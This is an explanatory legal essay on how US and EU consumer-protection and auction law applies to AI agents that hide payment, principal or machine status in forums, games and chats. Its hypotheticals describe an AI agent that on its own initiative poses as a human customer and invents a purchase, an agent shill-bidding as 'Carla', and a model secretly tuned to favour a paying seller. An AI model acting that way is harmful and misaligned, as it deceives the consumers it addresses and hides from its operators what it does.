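# Disclosure duties for AI agents in chats, games and forums

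## What can be hidden, and what makes hiding it unlawful

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to tell people something about a message or its sender that they could not easily find out themselves. Consumer protection law contains many such duties. For example, a company that pays for a flattering magazine article must make the payment clear to readers, and a shopkeeper may not pose as a customer to praise the shop in public. Legislators wrote most of these rules assuming that a human would be hiding the information.

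AI agents make that assumption less reliable. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a task and chooses its own steps, which can include messaging people and acting on websites. Anyone who runs one can give it an account in a shared social space, such as a chat, game, forum or marketplace, where people expect most of the others to be people. There the agent can work as a shill, posing as an independent customer, bidder or player while acting for the seller or operator. Human shills are an old problem, and the law has rules for them. A software shill also hides the fact that it isn't a person.

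### Payment, principal and machine status

A participant in a chat, game or forum can hide that it is paid, whom it acts for (its principal), and that it is a machine. These facts often occur together, but any one of them can stay hidden while the other two are visible.

Suppose a man introduces himself in a photography forum as a volunteer ambassador for a camera brand. Members know whom he speaks for and have no reason to doubt that he is human, but he doesn't tell them that he earns a commission on every camera. Another member admits that she writes for money and hides only her principal, letting everyone believe that her client is a shop stocking all the brands when it is the maker of one of them. On the camera maker's own website, customers can chat with "Emma from the sales team". If Emma is software, only that fact is hidden, because customers know which company she represents and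 that it wants to sell them something.

The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) give two more realistic examples. One is a video game influencer who is paid to play and stream a game. Appearing to enjoy the game counts as recommending it, so a streamer whose name and face are well known can endorse a game without commenting on its merits, and hide that the endorsement was paid for. The other is a virtual influencer, a computer-generated character that promotes products. Its audience may know that the character is artificial but not who pays for it.

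The disclosure needed depends on which fact is hidden. Interest disclosure identifies who pays for or stands behind a message, while AI-status disclosure makes clear that people are dealing with a machine. One cannot replace the other. Labeling a virtual influencer "AI-generated" leaves the sponsor hidden, and writing "paid partnership" under a forum post does not reveal that no person ever tried the product. Older consumer law mainly covers interest disclosure, for instance where an endorser has a material connection to the seller. Newer statutes such as California's BOT Act and Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act cover AI-status disclosure.

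### An account that recommends a headset

An invented case brings these facts together. A forum for flight simulator hobbyists has a member who has posted for some months about joysticks and screen mounts. A newcomer asks which headset to buy. The member recommends a particular model, warmly and with plausible detail. An AI agent runs the account, and nothing on the page reveals it. The story has three variants:

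1. The headset's maker runs the agent and has told it to recommend the product.
2. A hobbyist runs the agent for fun and has no link to the maker. The agent picked the headset because it did well in the reviews that the agent had read.
3. The maker runs the agent but told it only to "raise sales". The agent chose by itself to pose as a customer, and wrote that it had bought the headset in March. Nobody at the company planned this or noticed it.

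The newcomer has no way of telling which variant is true. In all of them a machine passes for a person, but only when the maker runs the agent does a commercial interest hide behind it as well. (An agent draws no wage. With software, the payment worth asking about is the money that reaches whoever runs it.)

### Deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act

In the United States, the general rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" unlawful but does not define "deceptive". In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) drew three elements from decided cases, with two commissioners dissenting. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit cited the statement with approval in *Kraft v. FTC* in 1992 (Fair, 2019).

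The FTC must first show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. It does not have to find anyone who was actually misled. Omissions are harder to judge than false statements, because not every omission is deceptive, even when the missing information would have helped. An omission meets this test when the seller's words or actions, or the setting of the sale, lead buyers to a false belief that the seller doesn't correct. In *Peacock Buick*, a case against a car dealer, the FTC reasoned that some people who see a late-model used car at close to list price will assume that nobody has used it in a way that badly hurts its value, so a dealer who doesn't disclose such use may mislead them. In *Leonard Porter*, the complaint alleged that buyers assumed unmarked craft products sold in Alaska were handmade by Alaska Natives, but the FTC dismissed it because its own lawyers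 had not shown that buyers believed this.

Both cases bear on whether an AI agent can lawfully hide that it is a machine. An account that never claims to be human makes no false statement about it, so the FTC would have to rely on what forum members assume about unlabelled accounts, and either presume that assumption or prove it. The presumption seems easy to make for a hobby forum, but in a game where half the opponents have always been computer-controlled, the FTC would probably need evidence, as in *Leonard Porter*.

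The FTC judges a practice by its effect on a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. A company is not liable for every outlandish misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a practice is deceptive if it misleads even "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", and if a seller targets a group such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers the effect on a reasonable member of that group. A seller who uses deception to make first contact with a buyer may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. The FTC reached this conclusion in a case about encyclopedia sales representatives who misrepresented the purpose of their first contact with customers. The same rule would apply to an agent that spends weeks making friends in a forum and reveals its sponsor only at the checkout.

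Finally, the fact must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does with regard to a product. The FTC presumes materiality for express claims, for matters such as safety and cost, and for omitted facts that the seller knew, or should have known, an ordinary consumer would need to evaluate the product. In other cases, it may need evidence, such as a reliable survey, credible testimony, or proof that people pay more for a product with the feature in question. It does not have to prove injury separately, because the policy statement treats injury and materiality as the same concept.

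Two footnotes may be the most useful passages for cases involving undisclosed AI agents. In them the FTC takes consumer preferences as given, without asking whether they have an objective basis, and cites a standard restatement of American tort law for the view that "sentimental" considerations can matter too. So a company could not defend itself by showing that its agent's advice on headsets was as good as any human's. If people would have weighed the advice differently knowing it came from a machine, its source is material. The FTC might well have to commission a survey to find out whether they would have.

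Intent is not one of the three elements, but it can make the FTC's case easier to prove. The FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended to convey it, and infers that an implied claim is material if the seller meant to make it. The requirement that speech be commercial limits the agency more firmly. The FTC's statement on advertising disguised as other content covers only the commercial speech that the agency has authority to regulate (FTC, 2016). In 2023, the FTC conceded that it cannot act even against fake followers if the buyer wants them out of vanity.

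### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The EU counterpart is the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which each member state must write into national law. It applies only to commercial practices by traders. A trader is a natural or legal person acting for purposes relating to a trade, business, craft or profession, or "anyone acting in the name of or on behalf of a trader". A commercial practice is any act, omission or communication by a trader directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers.

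A regulator does best to start with Annex I of the directive, which lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. If the facts match an entry, the regulator can establish its case without showing what effect the practice had on anyone. Entry 11 covers editorial content in the media that a trader has paid for without making that clear. Entry 22 covers falsely claiming, or creating the impression, that the trader is not acting for business purposes, and falsely representing oneself as a consumer.

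A practice that fits no entry may still break the rules on misleading practices. Parallel rules cover aggressive practices, such as harassment. A misleading action deceives, or is likely to deceive, the average consumer about a listed matter, including the motives for the practice, the nature of the sales process, and the identity and affiliation of the trader or the trader's agent. A misleading omission withholds material information that the average consumer needs, or fails to identify a commercial intent not already apparent from the context. In either case, the regulator must also show a likely effect on a "transactional decision", meaning a decision whether, how or on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right. As a fallback, a general clause makes a practice unfair if it falls short of professional diligence, roughly the care and good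 faith of an honest trader in that field, and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour.

The average consumer is a legal fiction, someone "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". National courts and authorities use their own judgement, not statistics, to decide how this person would react. Where a practice targets a particular group, the benchmark is the average member of that group, and a similar rule protects people whose age, infirmity or credulity makes them foreseeably vulnerable. The EU Court of Justice relaxed the standard slightly in November 2024, in *Compass Banca*. According to the case summary in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), the court held that cognitive biases can affect even an average consumer's decisions, but that not every risk of a bias distorts behaviour materially. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) called this a "cautious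 update" of the benchmark in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*.

US and EU law differ on which consumers must be misled, and the difference could matter more as agents spread. In the United States, misleading a significant minority is enough to make a practice deceptive. In the EU, outside the blacklist, the practice must mislead the average consumer, or the average member of a particular group if the minority forms one. As more people come to expect machines in forums, it gets harder to argue that the average consumer took an unlabelled account for a human. Widespread concealment would then weaken the EU rule against it, while the US test would probably stay effective for longer.

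The European Parliament and Council allow courts or authorities to order a trader to stop a practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence. Courts or authorities can also demand evidence for a trader's factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the trader doesn't provide it. For example, a maker whose agent wrote that it bought its headset in March would struggle to provide evidence of the purchase.

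The text has changed since 2005. The European Commission lists two amending directives, one that has applied since May 2022 and another since 27 September 2026. In November 2026 it proposed replacing the whole text with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the practices in Annex I. Parliament and Council have yet to take positions, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes, and the regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well it would protect consumers in relation to AI agents.

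### Four questions for every precedent

How far an older rule reaches an AI agent depends on four questions, and the headset shows why each of them matters.

1. Does the rule need a trader or a sale? Section 5 and the directive both need commerce of some kind. The maker's agent supplies it. The hobbyist's agent almost certainly does not, since a person who runs an account for fun is no trader and unpaid enthusiasm for a headset is hardly commercial speech. The newcomer believes in both cases that a person wrote the advice, and in both cases is wrong.

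2. What false impression does the rule target? The maker's agent creates two, that the advice is independent and that a human being gave it. Entry 22 catches the pretence of independence outright. None of the 31 entries in the 2005 blacklist deals with machines that pass for people, so a regulator who objects to that pretence has to use the rules on misleading practices and show a likely effect on a purchase. Section 5 produces a similar split: a maker should know that buyers need to hear who is behind a recommendation, which lets the FTC presume materiality, whereas machine status may take evidence.

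3. Must anyone have intended to mislead? When the instruction was only to "raise sales", nobody at the company did, and it is doubtful whether the word fits software at all. Neither the three elements of deception nor an EU order to stop depends on it. Some blacklist entries do: entry 13, on lookalike products, requires that the trader mislead "deliberately". Entry 22 contains no such word. Oddly, the variant with the least human intention behind it may be the easiest to prove, because the invented purchase in March is an express false claim, while an agent that merely recommends the headset has only kept quiet.

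4. Who is liable? The definition of a trader, which the European Parliament and Council have kept through the later amendments, starts from natural and legal persons. An agent is neither, so the likeliest reading treats its posts as the maker's own conduct. Other candidates are the marketing agency that set up the account, the company that supplied the model and the forum that hosted the post, and rules differ a good deal in which of them they reach.

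## Endorsers who hide that they are paid

American law has required publishers to disclose paid content for more than a century. The current rules are detailed enough to test against an AI agent almost clause by clause. They fit AI agents better than their age suggests, mostly because the FTC broadened one definition in 2023.

### From newspapers to influencers

In August 1912 Congress required newspapers and magazines that used the cheap second-class postal rate to mark paid articles plainly as "advertisement". The statute, as the U.S. Supreme Court quoted it a year later, made it a crime for an editor or publisher to leave the word out. Publishers of two New York newspapers challenged the statute as regulation of the press. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lewis Publishing Company v. Morgan*, they lost unanimously because the government may check that papers qualify for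 the reduced rate.

Broadcasters had a similar duty to name their sponsors, which Congress carried into Section 317 of the Communications Act of 1934. But stations could not announce payments they didn't know about, and in the 1950s record companies secretly paid disc jockeys to play their songs, a practice known as payola. In 1960 Congress required both the payer and the recipient to tell the station about such payments, so that the station could tell its listeners.

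The FTC's Endorsement Guides cover endorsements in general. The FTC completed them in 1980 with television and print in mind, extended them to bloggers and social media in 2009, and last revised them in 2023. It describes them as interpretations of Section 5. A breach strongly suggests illegality, but because the Guides are not regulations, the FTC must still prove deception in each case.

### The parts of § 255.5

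Section 255.5 of the FTC's Guides requires disclosure when an endorser and a seller have a connection that might materially affect the weight or credibility of the endorsement and that the audience does not reasonably expect. The FTC wrote that such a connection "must be disclosed clearly and conspicuously", without saying who must disclose it. Under other paragraphs, both the advertiser and the endorser can be liable.

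An endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. It can be made without words, as when a famous golfer hits a recognizable ball. An announcer whom viewers know only as the company's voice is not an endorser. If a dog owner posts praise for a dog food she bought with her own money, her post is not an endorsement in this sense, because nobody can attribute it to the manufacturer. But if the manufacturer puts her post on its homepage, the post becomes an endorsement, and the manufacturer is responsible for it.

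Besides wages, connections include family ties, friendships, free products, early access to a game and the chance of winning a prize. The endorser must say enough about the connection for people to judge its significance, but doesn't have to state the amount paid. In one of the FTC's examples, a consumer reviews a 99-cent game app and discloses that the app was free, but not that the developer also paid the reviewer $50. That disclosure is inadequate because it suggests that the reviewer received only the free app.

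Some connections between endorsers and marketers are too slight to matter, but the FTC declined to specify how large a discount has to be or for how many years a gift stays relevant. A commenter wanted marketers to have to prove that their audience already understood the connection. The FTC replied that it bears the burden of proving materiality in a Section 5 case and cannot shift it.

Audience expectation is the hardest part of the rule to apply. Viewers assume that a film star in a television commercial was paid, so no disclosure is needed. But when a tennis player on a talk show credits a particular eye clinic with her recent success, many viewers will not assume that the clinic paid her. Disclosure is required if a "significant minority" of the audience doesn't understand or expect the link between endorser and seller. One commenter argued that video game players know that influencers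 get games early. The FTC replied that this may be true, but that viewers still wouldn't know whether a given influencer received early access or a large payment. The reply matters for AI agents because their operators are most likely to defend themselves by saying that everyone knows these accounts are full of advertising.

### When a notice is unavoidable

A clear and conspicuous notice is hard to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. It has to be in the same form and language as the claim, so a spoken recommendation needs a spoken notice. On social media and elsewhere online, the FTC says the notice should also be "unavoidable".

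The FTC's examples make "unavoidable" fairly concrete. A notice is avoidable if people can take in the endorsement without also encountering the notice. A line on an influencer's profile page fails because readers of a post may never open the profile, and a notice behind a link labeled "more" fails too. A platform's built-in label can also fail. The FTC rejects one in small white text on a light background, competing with other text, in a post that vanishes after five seconds. A notice that works on a computer screen but not on a phone is inadequate because some people will be reading on phones.

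Disclosure is not always enough. If a headphone review site takes money from manufacturers for higher places in its ranking, the FTC treats the ranking as deceptive even if the site discloses the payments, because the payments determine the order. If a site ranks honestly and only earns commission on sales, disclosing the commission is enough.

### Four cases from the games business

The simplest case involved Deutsch LA, the advertising agency for Sony's PlayStation Vita. About a month before the handheld console went on sale in the United States in February 2012, an assistant account executive emailed the whole agency, asking staff to tweet about it under the hashtag "#gamechanger". Several did so from their personal accounts without mentioning where they worked. The FTC (2014) objected that the tweets did not reflect the views of consumers who had used the console and that they hid the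 writers' employer. Deutsch LA accepted an order not to do it again. The FTC did not charge Sony over the tweets, though Sony had to offer early buyers $25 or a $50 voucher because of false claims about the console's features.

Machinima, an online entertainment network, paid YouTubers to praise Microsoft's Xbox One. One of them, Tom Cassell, received $30,000 for two videos, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *FTC slaps Machinima for deceptive Xbox One ad campaign*. The contract required creators to be positive, work in set talking points and keep the deal confidential "in perpetuity". In a second phase, Machinima offered its other influencers $1 for every 1,000 views. The FTC settlement announced in September 2015 barred Machinima from paying any influencer who had not made the required disclosures, and required it to check within 90 days of a campaign's start that influencers were still disclosing.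 FTC staff closed their investigation of Microsoft and its media agency, Starcom.

In 2014, Warner Bros. paid influencers from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars each for positive gameplay videos promoting *Middle Earth: Shadow of Mordor*. It told them to disclose the sponsorship in the video's description box, but it also required so much other text there that most of the notices were hidden behind a "Show More" button. Videos shared on Facebook and Twitter didn't even have the button. Some influencers disclosed only that they had received early access. The FTC counted more than 5.5 million views of the sponsored videos, 3.7 million of them on PewDiePie's channel. Its 2016 order required the company to educate its influencers, monitor their videos and, in some circumstances, withhold payment. The order did not include a fine (Fortune, 2016).

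Cassell was involved in another FTC case in 2017, this time as an owner. He and Trevor Martin ran CSGO Lotto, a site where people gambled with "skins", tradable decorations for weapons in the game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. Both men posted videos of themselves gambling there without adequately disclosing that they owned the site. One of Martin's was titled "HOW TO WIN $13,000 IN 5 MINUTES". They also paid other influencers between $2,500 and $55,000 to promote the site and forbade them to criticize it. This was the FTC's first case against individual influencers. It ended with an order to disclose and, according to Manatt's *FTC Settles Social Media Influencer Investigation With CSGO Lotto*, ten years of additional oversight, but again no fine. Civil penalties apply only when someone violates a final order.

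### Polymarket's paid creators

A decade later the same methods turned up on a larger scale at Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. Two news investigations appeared in June 2026. The first, Politico's *‘Unbelievable how accurate’* (2026), drew on 14 months of records and found that none of the influencers' posts on X in that time disclosed a paid promotion. The Block's *Polymarket paid creators to stage fake winning bets on dummy sites* reported that the company's chief marketing officer had sent creators at least $350,000 from a personal PayPal account. The Columbia Journalism Review, however, found dozens of paid posts that carried X's label for paid partnerships.

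In the second investigation, the Wall Street Journal analyzed more than 1,100 TikTok videos from 10 creators. Most showed fake trades on dummy copies of Polymarket's site. The newspaper reported that Polymarket had told creators to "hide that they were being paid", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Polymarket's viral videos showed people winning big, but the bets were fake* (2026). CBS News' *Polymarket launches probe after Wall Street Journal report alleges deceptive marketing* (2026) gives $1.9 million as the total of the false winnings, but Angelo's *Internal videos show how Polymarket trained creators on fake bets* (2026) gives the same figure as the value of the bets. Angelo also describes a training video for creators and a list of words, including "gambling", that some creators had to avoid.

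The National Association of Consumer Advocates then sued Polymarket in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia. Its *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) alleges the hidden payments, the fake bets and "clipping", which meant paying people to cut Polymarket's influencer videos into short segments and make them go viral. The clippers posted from fake accounts for $1 per 1,000 views, the same rate that Machinima had offered, and were told not to let the videos "feel like ads or promotions", according to the summary in Kelley Drye's *All Bets are Off as Polymarket Faces Lawsuit Over Influencer Campaigns*. These are one side's claims. Polymarket told CBS News that it was auditing its promotional content.

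Clipping is the part of the Polymarket story closest to AI agents. Clippers are paid by the piece to find striking moments, cut them out and post them from accounts that look like fans' accounts. An agent can do all of that without being paid, and it would leave less evidence. Reporters pieced the story together from payment records and interviews with creators, and a company that runs its own agents has no creators to pay or for reporters to interview.

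### Paid editorial content in the EU

The nearest European rule is entry 11 of the directive's blacklist, which covers paid editorial content. What counts as payment was uncertain until the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Peek & Cloppenburg* (C-371/20) in September 2021. The fashion magazine *Grazia* had invited its readers to a shopping evening at the stores of the German retailer Peek & Cloppenburg, and illustrated the invitation with photographs that the retailer supplied free of charge. A legally separate retailer of the same name sued. The court held that any benefit with an economic value counts as payment, including the use of protected photographs, as long as there is a definite link between the benefit and the publication.

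On that reasoning, a headset maker that gave a hobbyist free computing credit in return for favorable posts by their agent would be paying for promotion. The entry fits much less well when the maker runs the agent itself, because it then pays nobody for the post. A forum post also may not count as "editorial content in the media", although the European Commission's guidance interprets the phrase broadly enough to cover some influencer content. A regulator would do better with entry 22, which bans posing as a consumer and requires neither payment nor editorial content.

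### How often human endorsers disclose

Compliance among human endorsers is poor, though how poor depends on the measure. In a sweep published in February 2024, the European Commission and national authorities examined 576 influencers and found that 97% posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it. They also found that 38% did not use the platforms' labels, such as Instagram's "paid partnership", and some of these used vaguer words like "collaboration" instead.

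*How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?*, by Daniel Ershov, Yanting He and Stephan Seiler, analyzed more than 100 million Twitter posts about brands and estimated that 96% of the sponsored ones carried no disclosure. The share fell only slightly over time, despite stronger enforcement. This figure is not comparable to the Commission's 20%, because it counts posts rather than people. An influencer who labels nine paid posts out of ten fails the Commission's test, but only one in ten of those posts would count as undisclosed in the Twitter study. The study also had to infer which posts were sponsored, because outsiders cannot see the payments, and its estimate would be too high if the method classified unpaid enthusiasm as sponsorship.

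Payment records avoid that problem. Politico had some, and found no disclosures at all, but for one advertiser that was hardly chosen at random.

It isn't clear that AI agents would disclose payment less reliably than human influencers. An influencer has to remember the notice in every post and may fear that it will put followers off. An agent's operator can write the notice into the instructions once, and it will probably appear most of the time. But the operator can just as easily tell the agent to omit the notice, and that single decision would leave thousands of posts without it.

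### When the endorser is software

The 2023 revision closed the most obvious loophole by specifying that an endorser "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution". One commenter suggested that the new wording should name virtual influencers if it was meant for them. The FTC answered that it also wanted to cover the writers of fake reviews and "non-existent entities that purport to give endorsements". A forum member invented by an AI agent clearly fits that description.

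It is less clear whose connection counts when the endorser is an agent. Section 255.5 concerns a link between the endorser and the seller, and an agent receives nothing from anyone. One of the FTC's examples involves a "dog influencer", a dog with a social media account and many followers. If a manufacturer sends the owner a year's worth of dog food coupons and asks for the brand to feature in the dog's feed, the resulting posts are endorsements. The benefit to the person who controls the account is what counts, and the same reading works for an agent. If its operator earns commission on the products it recommends, the operator has to disclose that, just as a coffee blogger with affiliate links does. If the seller is the operator, the agent's apparent independence is false, as in another example where a trampoline manufacturer runs a review site under the name of an independent institute.

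The case is harder when the operator doesn't know about the money. Suppose the company supplying the AI model has a deal with a headset maker and has tuned the model to favor its products. A hobbyist who builds a forum agent on that model has no connection to disclose, and the model company never posts anything. The Guides do not settle who owes the forum a notice. The FTC could argue that the headset maker is an advertiser with an undisclosed link to its endorser, or that the model company resembles the intermediaries, such as advertising agencies, that may be liable for their part in an endorsement. Both arguments seem reasonable, but no case supports either. Congress faced the same gap with payola, and it required everyone who pays or takes money to pass the information along until it reaches whoever addresses the audience. A similar duty would suit chains of software suppliers rather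 well.

If an advertisement represents that the endorser uses the product, the endorser must have been a "bona fide user" at the time. An agent cannot wear a headset, so any claim that it has done so is false, even with "#ad" added. The tweets from Deutsch LA had the same defect, and they also failed to disclose the employer. Software products are a less clear case. An agent that has called a flight-booking service ten thousand times has in some sense used it more than any human customer, and could report how often the service failed. The Guides allow endorsements that reflect an endorser's "findings", and a failure rate is a finding. But readers who believe that a person wrote "I use it all the time and love it" will imagine a person's experience, and the FTC would examine how readers understood the claim.

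Finally, a group of friends might add a general-purpose assistant to their chat. Someone asks where to buy running shoes, and the assistant names a shop that pays the assistant's provider. Everybody knows that the assistant is a machine, so only the payment is hidden. If the assistant belonged to the shop, it would resemble the announcer who speaks for the company, and its answer would not be an endorsement. But people are likely to take a general-purpose assistant's answer as its own assessment of the shops. The payment is clearly a commercial connection, and at least a significant minority of people will probably not expect it in an answer that looks like every other answer.

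The notice has to reach everyone in the chat. A sentence in the terms of service, or a message seen only by the person who installed the assistant, is no better than a disclosure on an influencer's profile page. Friends who join later or receive the recommendation as a forwarded message would miss it, like the people who saw the *Shadow of Mordor* videos on Facebook. The notice therefore belongs in every recommendation, and the assistant should speak it aloud if it talks to players over a game's voice channel. But if the shop comes first only because it paid, the assistant is doing the same thing as the headphone site with its ranking, and in the FTC's view disclosure cannot cure that.

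### The headset recommendation again

The first variant of the headset story, in which the maker told its agent to recommend the product, closely matches an example in the Guides. In that example, an employee of a robot manufacturer promotes the company's new product in an online robotics community whose members don't know where the employee works. The FTC requires the employee to disclose the relationship clearly and conspicuously. The same reasoning applies when software replaces the employee, except that the duty then falls on the maker alone.

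The hobbyist's agent has no duty to disclose under § 255.5. Like the dog owner who bought the food with her own money, it posts without a seller's involvement, so there is no endorsement and no connection to disclose. The newcomer still believes that a person gave the advice, but the Guides do not require anyone to correct that belief. An affiliate link in the post would create a duty to disclose the commission, but not the fact that an AI wrote the post.

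In the third variant, the maker asked only for higher sales, and the agent falsely claimed to have made a purchase in March. The maker might point out that, in the robotics example, an employer has to monitor its staff's posts only if it directed them or has reason to know about them. The FTC could reply that this comparison probably doesn't help the maker much, because an employee can praise a headset in her free time, while an agent deployed to raise sales is always working for the maker. An advertiser can also be liable for a deceptive endorsement when the endorser is not, and the FTC treats good-faith monitoring as lowering the risk of enforcement, not as a safe harbor. The maker would therefore be responsible for two separate faults, the hidden connection and the false claim of use.

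If the agent had opened with "I post for the company that makes this headset", it would have avoided the first fault. The post would also no longer have been an endorsement, because readers would have taken it as the maker's own advertising. Such advertising is lawful if it is true, but many hobby forums would have quickly deleted the post.

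## Sellers who pose as customers, reviewers or bidders

A headset maker that cannot advertise openly in a hobby forum may be tempted to post there as a satisfied customer. This goes further than hiding a payment to a real streamer who has played the game, because the seller invents the independent person whose opinion readers think they are getting. Courts dealt with this early on in cases about auctions, where shills ("puffers" in older judgments) bid up the price of things they do not intend to buy.

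### Secret bids

In the English case *Bexwell v Christie* (1776), a horse's owner sued an auctioneer for selling it to the highest bidder for less than £15, the minimum the owner had privately set. The owner lost. Lord Mansfield reasoned that the private instruction amounted to a secret £15 bid by the owner, and that such a bid defrauds the public because people come to an auction trusting that the goods will go to the "highest real bidder". The Supreme Court of Rhode Island quoted that phrase with approval in *Hartwell v. Gurney* (1888).

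Mansfield let honest sellers protect themselves by either opening the bidding at the lowest price they would accept or announcing in the conditions of sale that they might bid. Lord Ashburton had made such an announcement when he sold a large estate, and then bid once himself. The West Virginia Supreme Court's *Peck v. List*, which reproduces most of Mansfield's opinion, also records his answer to the excuse that secret bidding was common. He said that gaming and swindling were common too, and the law forbade them. A company that defends its undisclosed agents by pointing out that all its competitors run them deserves the same answer, because the people deceived by a common practice may not know about it.

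The modern British rule is section 57 of the *Sale of Goods Act 1979*. Unless the seller has announced a right to bid, the seller may not bid or employ anyone to bid, and the auctioneer may not knowingly accept such a bid. The buyer may treat a sale that breaks this rule as fraudulent. The courts also apply the rule to disguised bidding. According to the Estates Gazette report of *Barry v Heathcote Ball*, an auctioneer who withdraws a lot from a sale without reserve because the bids are too low is doing something "tantamount to bidding on behalf of the seller".

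An auction seller who reserves the right to bid needs to give only one general notice before the sale, while the FTC requires endorsers to make their disclosure unavoidable wherever the recommendation appears. The difference makes sense because everyone at an auction bids on the same conditions, and a bidder who knows that the seller may be bidding can decide what the item is worth to her and bid no higher. A newcomer to a forum may arrive in the middle of a thread from a search engine and miss a general notice, and he asks for advice because he doesn't know what a good headset is worth. A general notice would work better in a game where every player passes through the same lobby before a match.

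Even when a seller in Britain has announced a right to bid, only "the seller or any one person on his behalf" may do so. Read literally, this might let a seller run forty bidding accounts through software, because software is not a person and the seller would be doing all the bidding. A court would probably reject that reading. In *Wheeler v Collier*, one of the cases that the West Virginia Supreme Court reviewed, Lord Tenterden remarked that it makes a material difference to a buyer whether he sees one person or two bidding against him.

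### What a deceived bidder gets back

Suppose a seller in New York auctions a used flight simulator cockpit without announcing that the seller reserves the right to bid. Ann bids $300 and Ben bids $350. The seller's AI agent, using the name "Carla", bids $400. Ben bids $450, Carla bids $500, and Ben wins with a bid of $550.

Section 2-328(4) of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states enact, gives Ben two options once he discovers who Carla is. Under New York's version, set out in the New York State Senate's *Sale by Auction* (2014), he may cancel the sale and recover his $550, or keep the cockpit "at the price of the last good faith bid". The last genuine bid before Carla joined in was his $350, so if he keeps the cockpit he gets $200 back. (Ben also made his $550 bid in good faith, in the sense that he meant to pay it, but if that bid counted, he would get no refund for keeping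 the cockpit.) Britain's section 57 mentions only the first option.

The second option works because Ann and Ben were real bidders. If the seller had also run Ann, Ben's $350 would have been a response to a false bid of $300, and a court would have no genuine bid from before the false ones to use as the price. A seller with enough agents can therefore leave the buyer with little except the right to cancel. Both statutes also cover only goods, which probably excludes a weapon decoration that a player buys in a game's auction house.

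A shill sometimes wins an auction by accident. In *Hartwell v. Gurney*, Joseph Gurney was selling a bankrupt man's summer hotel for the benefit of his creditors, and employed David Goff to keep the price up. Goff bid $3,500, beating a genuine bid of $3,475, and the genuine bidder no longer wanted the hotel when Gurney later offered it to him. The Supreme Court of Rhode Island made Gurney keep the hotel and account to the creditors for $3,500. It accepted that he had meant to help them, but held that he had taken the risk of the bid when he made it. A seller whose AI agent accidentally outbids the genuine bidders should expect the same treatment.

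### Reverb, Sunday Riley and Devumi

Reverb Communications was a public relations agency that developers hired to promote their video games. Between November 2008 and May 2009, according to the FTC, Reverb and its owner, Tracie Snitker, posted reviews of clients' games in Apple's iTunes store under account names that looked like those of ordinary customers. The agency often received a percentage of the games' sales. The FTC quotes the phrases "Amazing new game", "Really Cool Game" and "[Company] does it again!" from the reviews.

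Reverb contended that the reviews were honest praise from a few employees acting independently, as The Register (2010) reported. That may have been true, but the FTC's complaint was about who was praising the games, and the agency's employees were not independent customers even if their praise was sincere. The final order required Reverb and Snitker to remove the reviews and barred them from posing as ordinary consumers again.

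A later case shows how much work this kind of posing took. Managers of the cosmetics company Sunday Riley, including its founder, Riley herself, reviewed their own products on the website of the retailer Sephora from 2015 to 2017. In an email that the FTC obtained, Riley told each employee to set up three accounts with different identities, always give five stars and "dislike" negative reviews until they disappeared. It also included step-by-step instructions for creating the personas and hiding the computers' location.

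On the same day in 2019, the FTC announced its first case over the sale of fake followers, against Devumi. The company had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers from customers including athletes, musicians and law firm partners, and had made more than 32,000 sales of fake YouTube views. The customers did the deceiving by displaying the inflated numbers. The FTC argued that Devumi had supplied them with the means to deceive, which is itself a deceptive practice. That argument could matter to companies that rent out ready-made personas.

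### The FTC's 2024 rule

In these cases the FTC relied on the general ban on deception. Since 21 October 2024 it has also been able to seek civil penalties for a first breach of its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), 16 CFR Part 465. The rule treats a review or testimonial as fake or false if it materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. What the FTC must prove about the business's knowledge depends on what the business did.

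| Conduct | Who is liable | Knowledge required for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, creating or selling a fake review or testimonial | A business | None |
| Buying a fake review, or spreading a fake testimonial, about what it sells | A business | It knew or should have known |
| Obtaining a fake review from staff, agents or their immediate relatives for another website | A business | It knew or should have known |
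| Writing about one's own company without disclosing the relationship | An officer or manager | None |
| Spreading an insider's testimonial without disclosure | A business | It knew or should have known of the relationship |
| Asking staff or relatives for reviews that then appear without disclosure | An officer or manager | Discouraged disclosure, failed to ask for it, or should have noticed its absence and did nothing |
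| Selling or obtaining fake signs of social media influence for commercial use | Anyone | They knew or should have known |

A business can face civil penalties only if it knew that its conduct was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it, or if the circumstances fairly imply that it knew. But the FTC can recover consumers' losses regardless of what the business knew.

This split works well for the headset agent, which was told only to raise sales and invented a purchase. If the agent's posts count as the maker's, the maker has "created" a false testimonial, and its ignorance is no defence to a claim for buyers' losses. To win a penalty, the FTC would have to show that anyone who tells software to raise sales and lets it post in a forum must realize that it is likely to invent testimonials. That becomes easier to argue as more agents are caught doing it.

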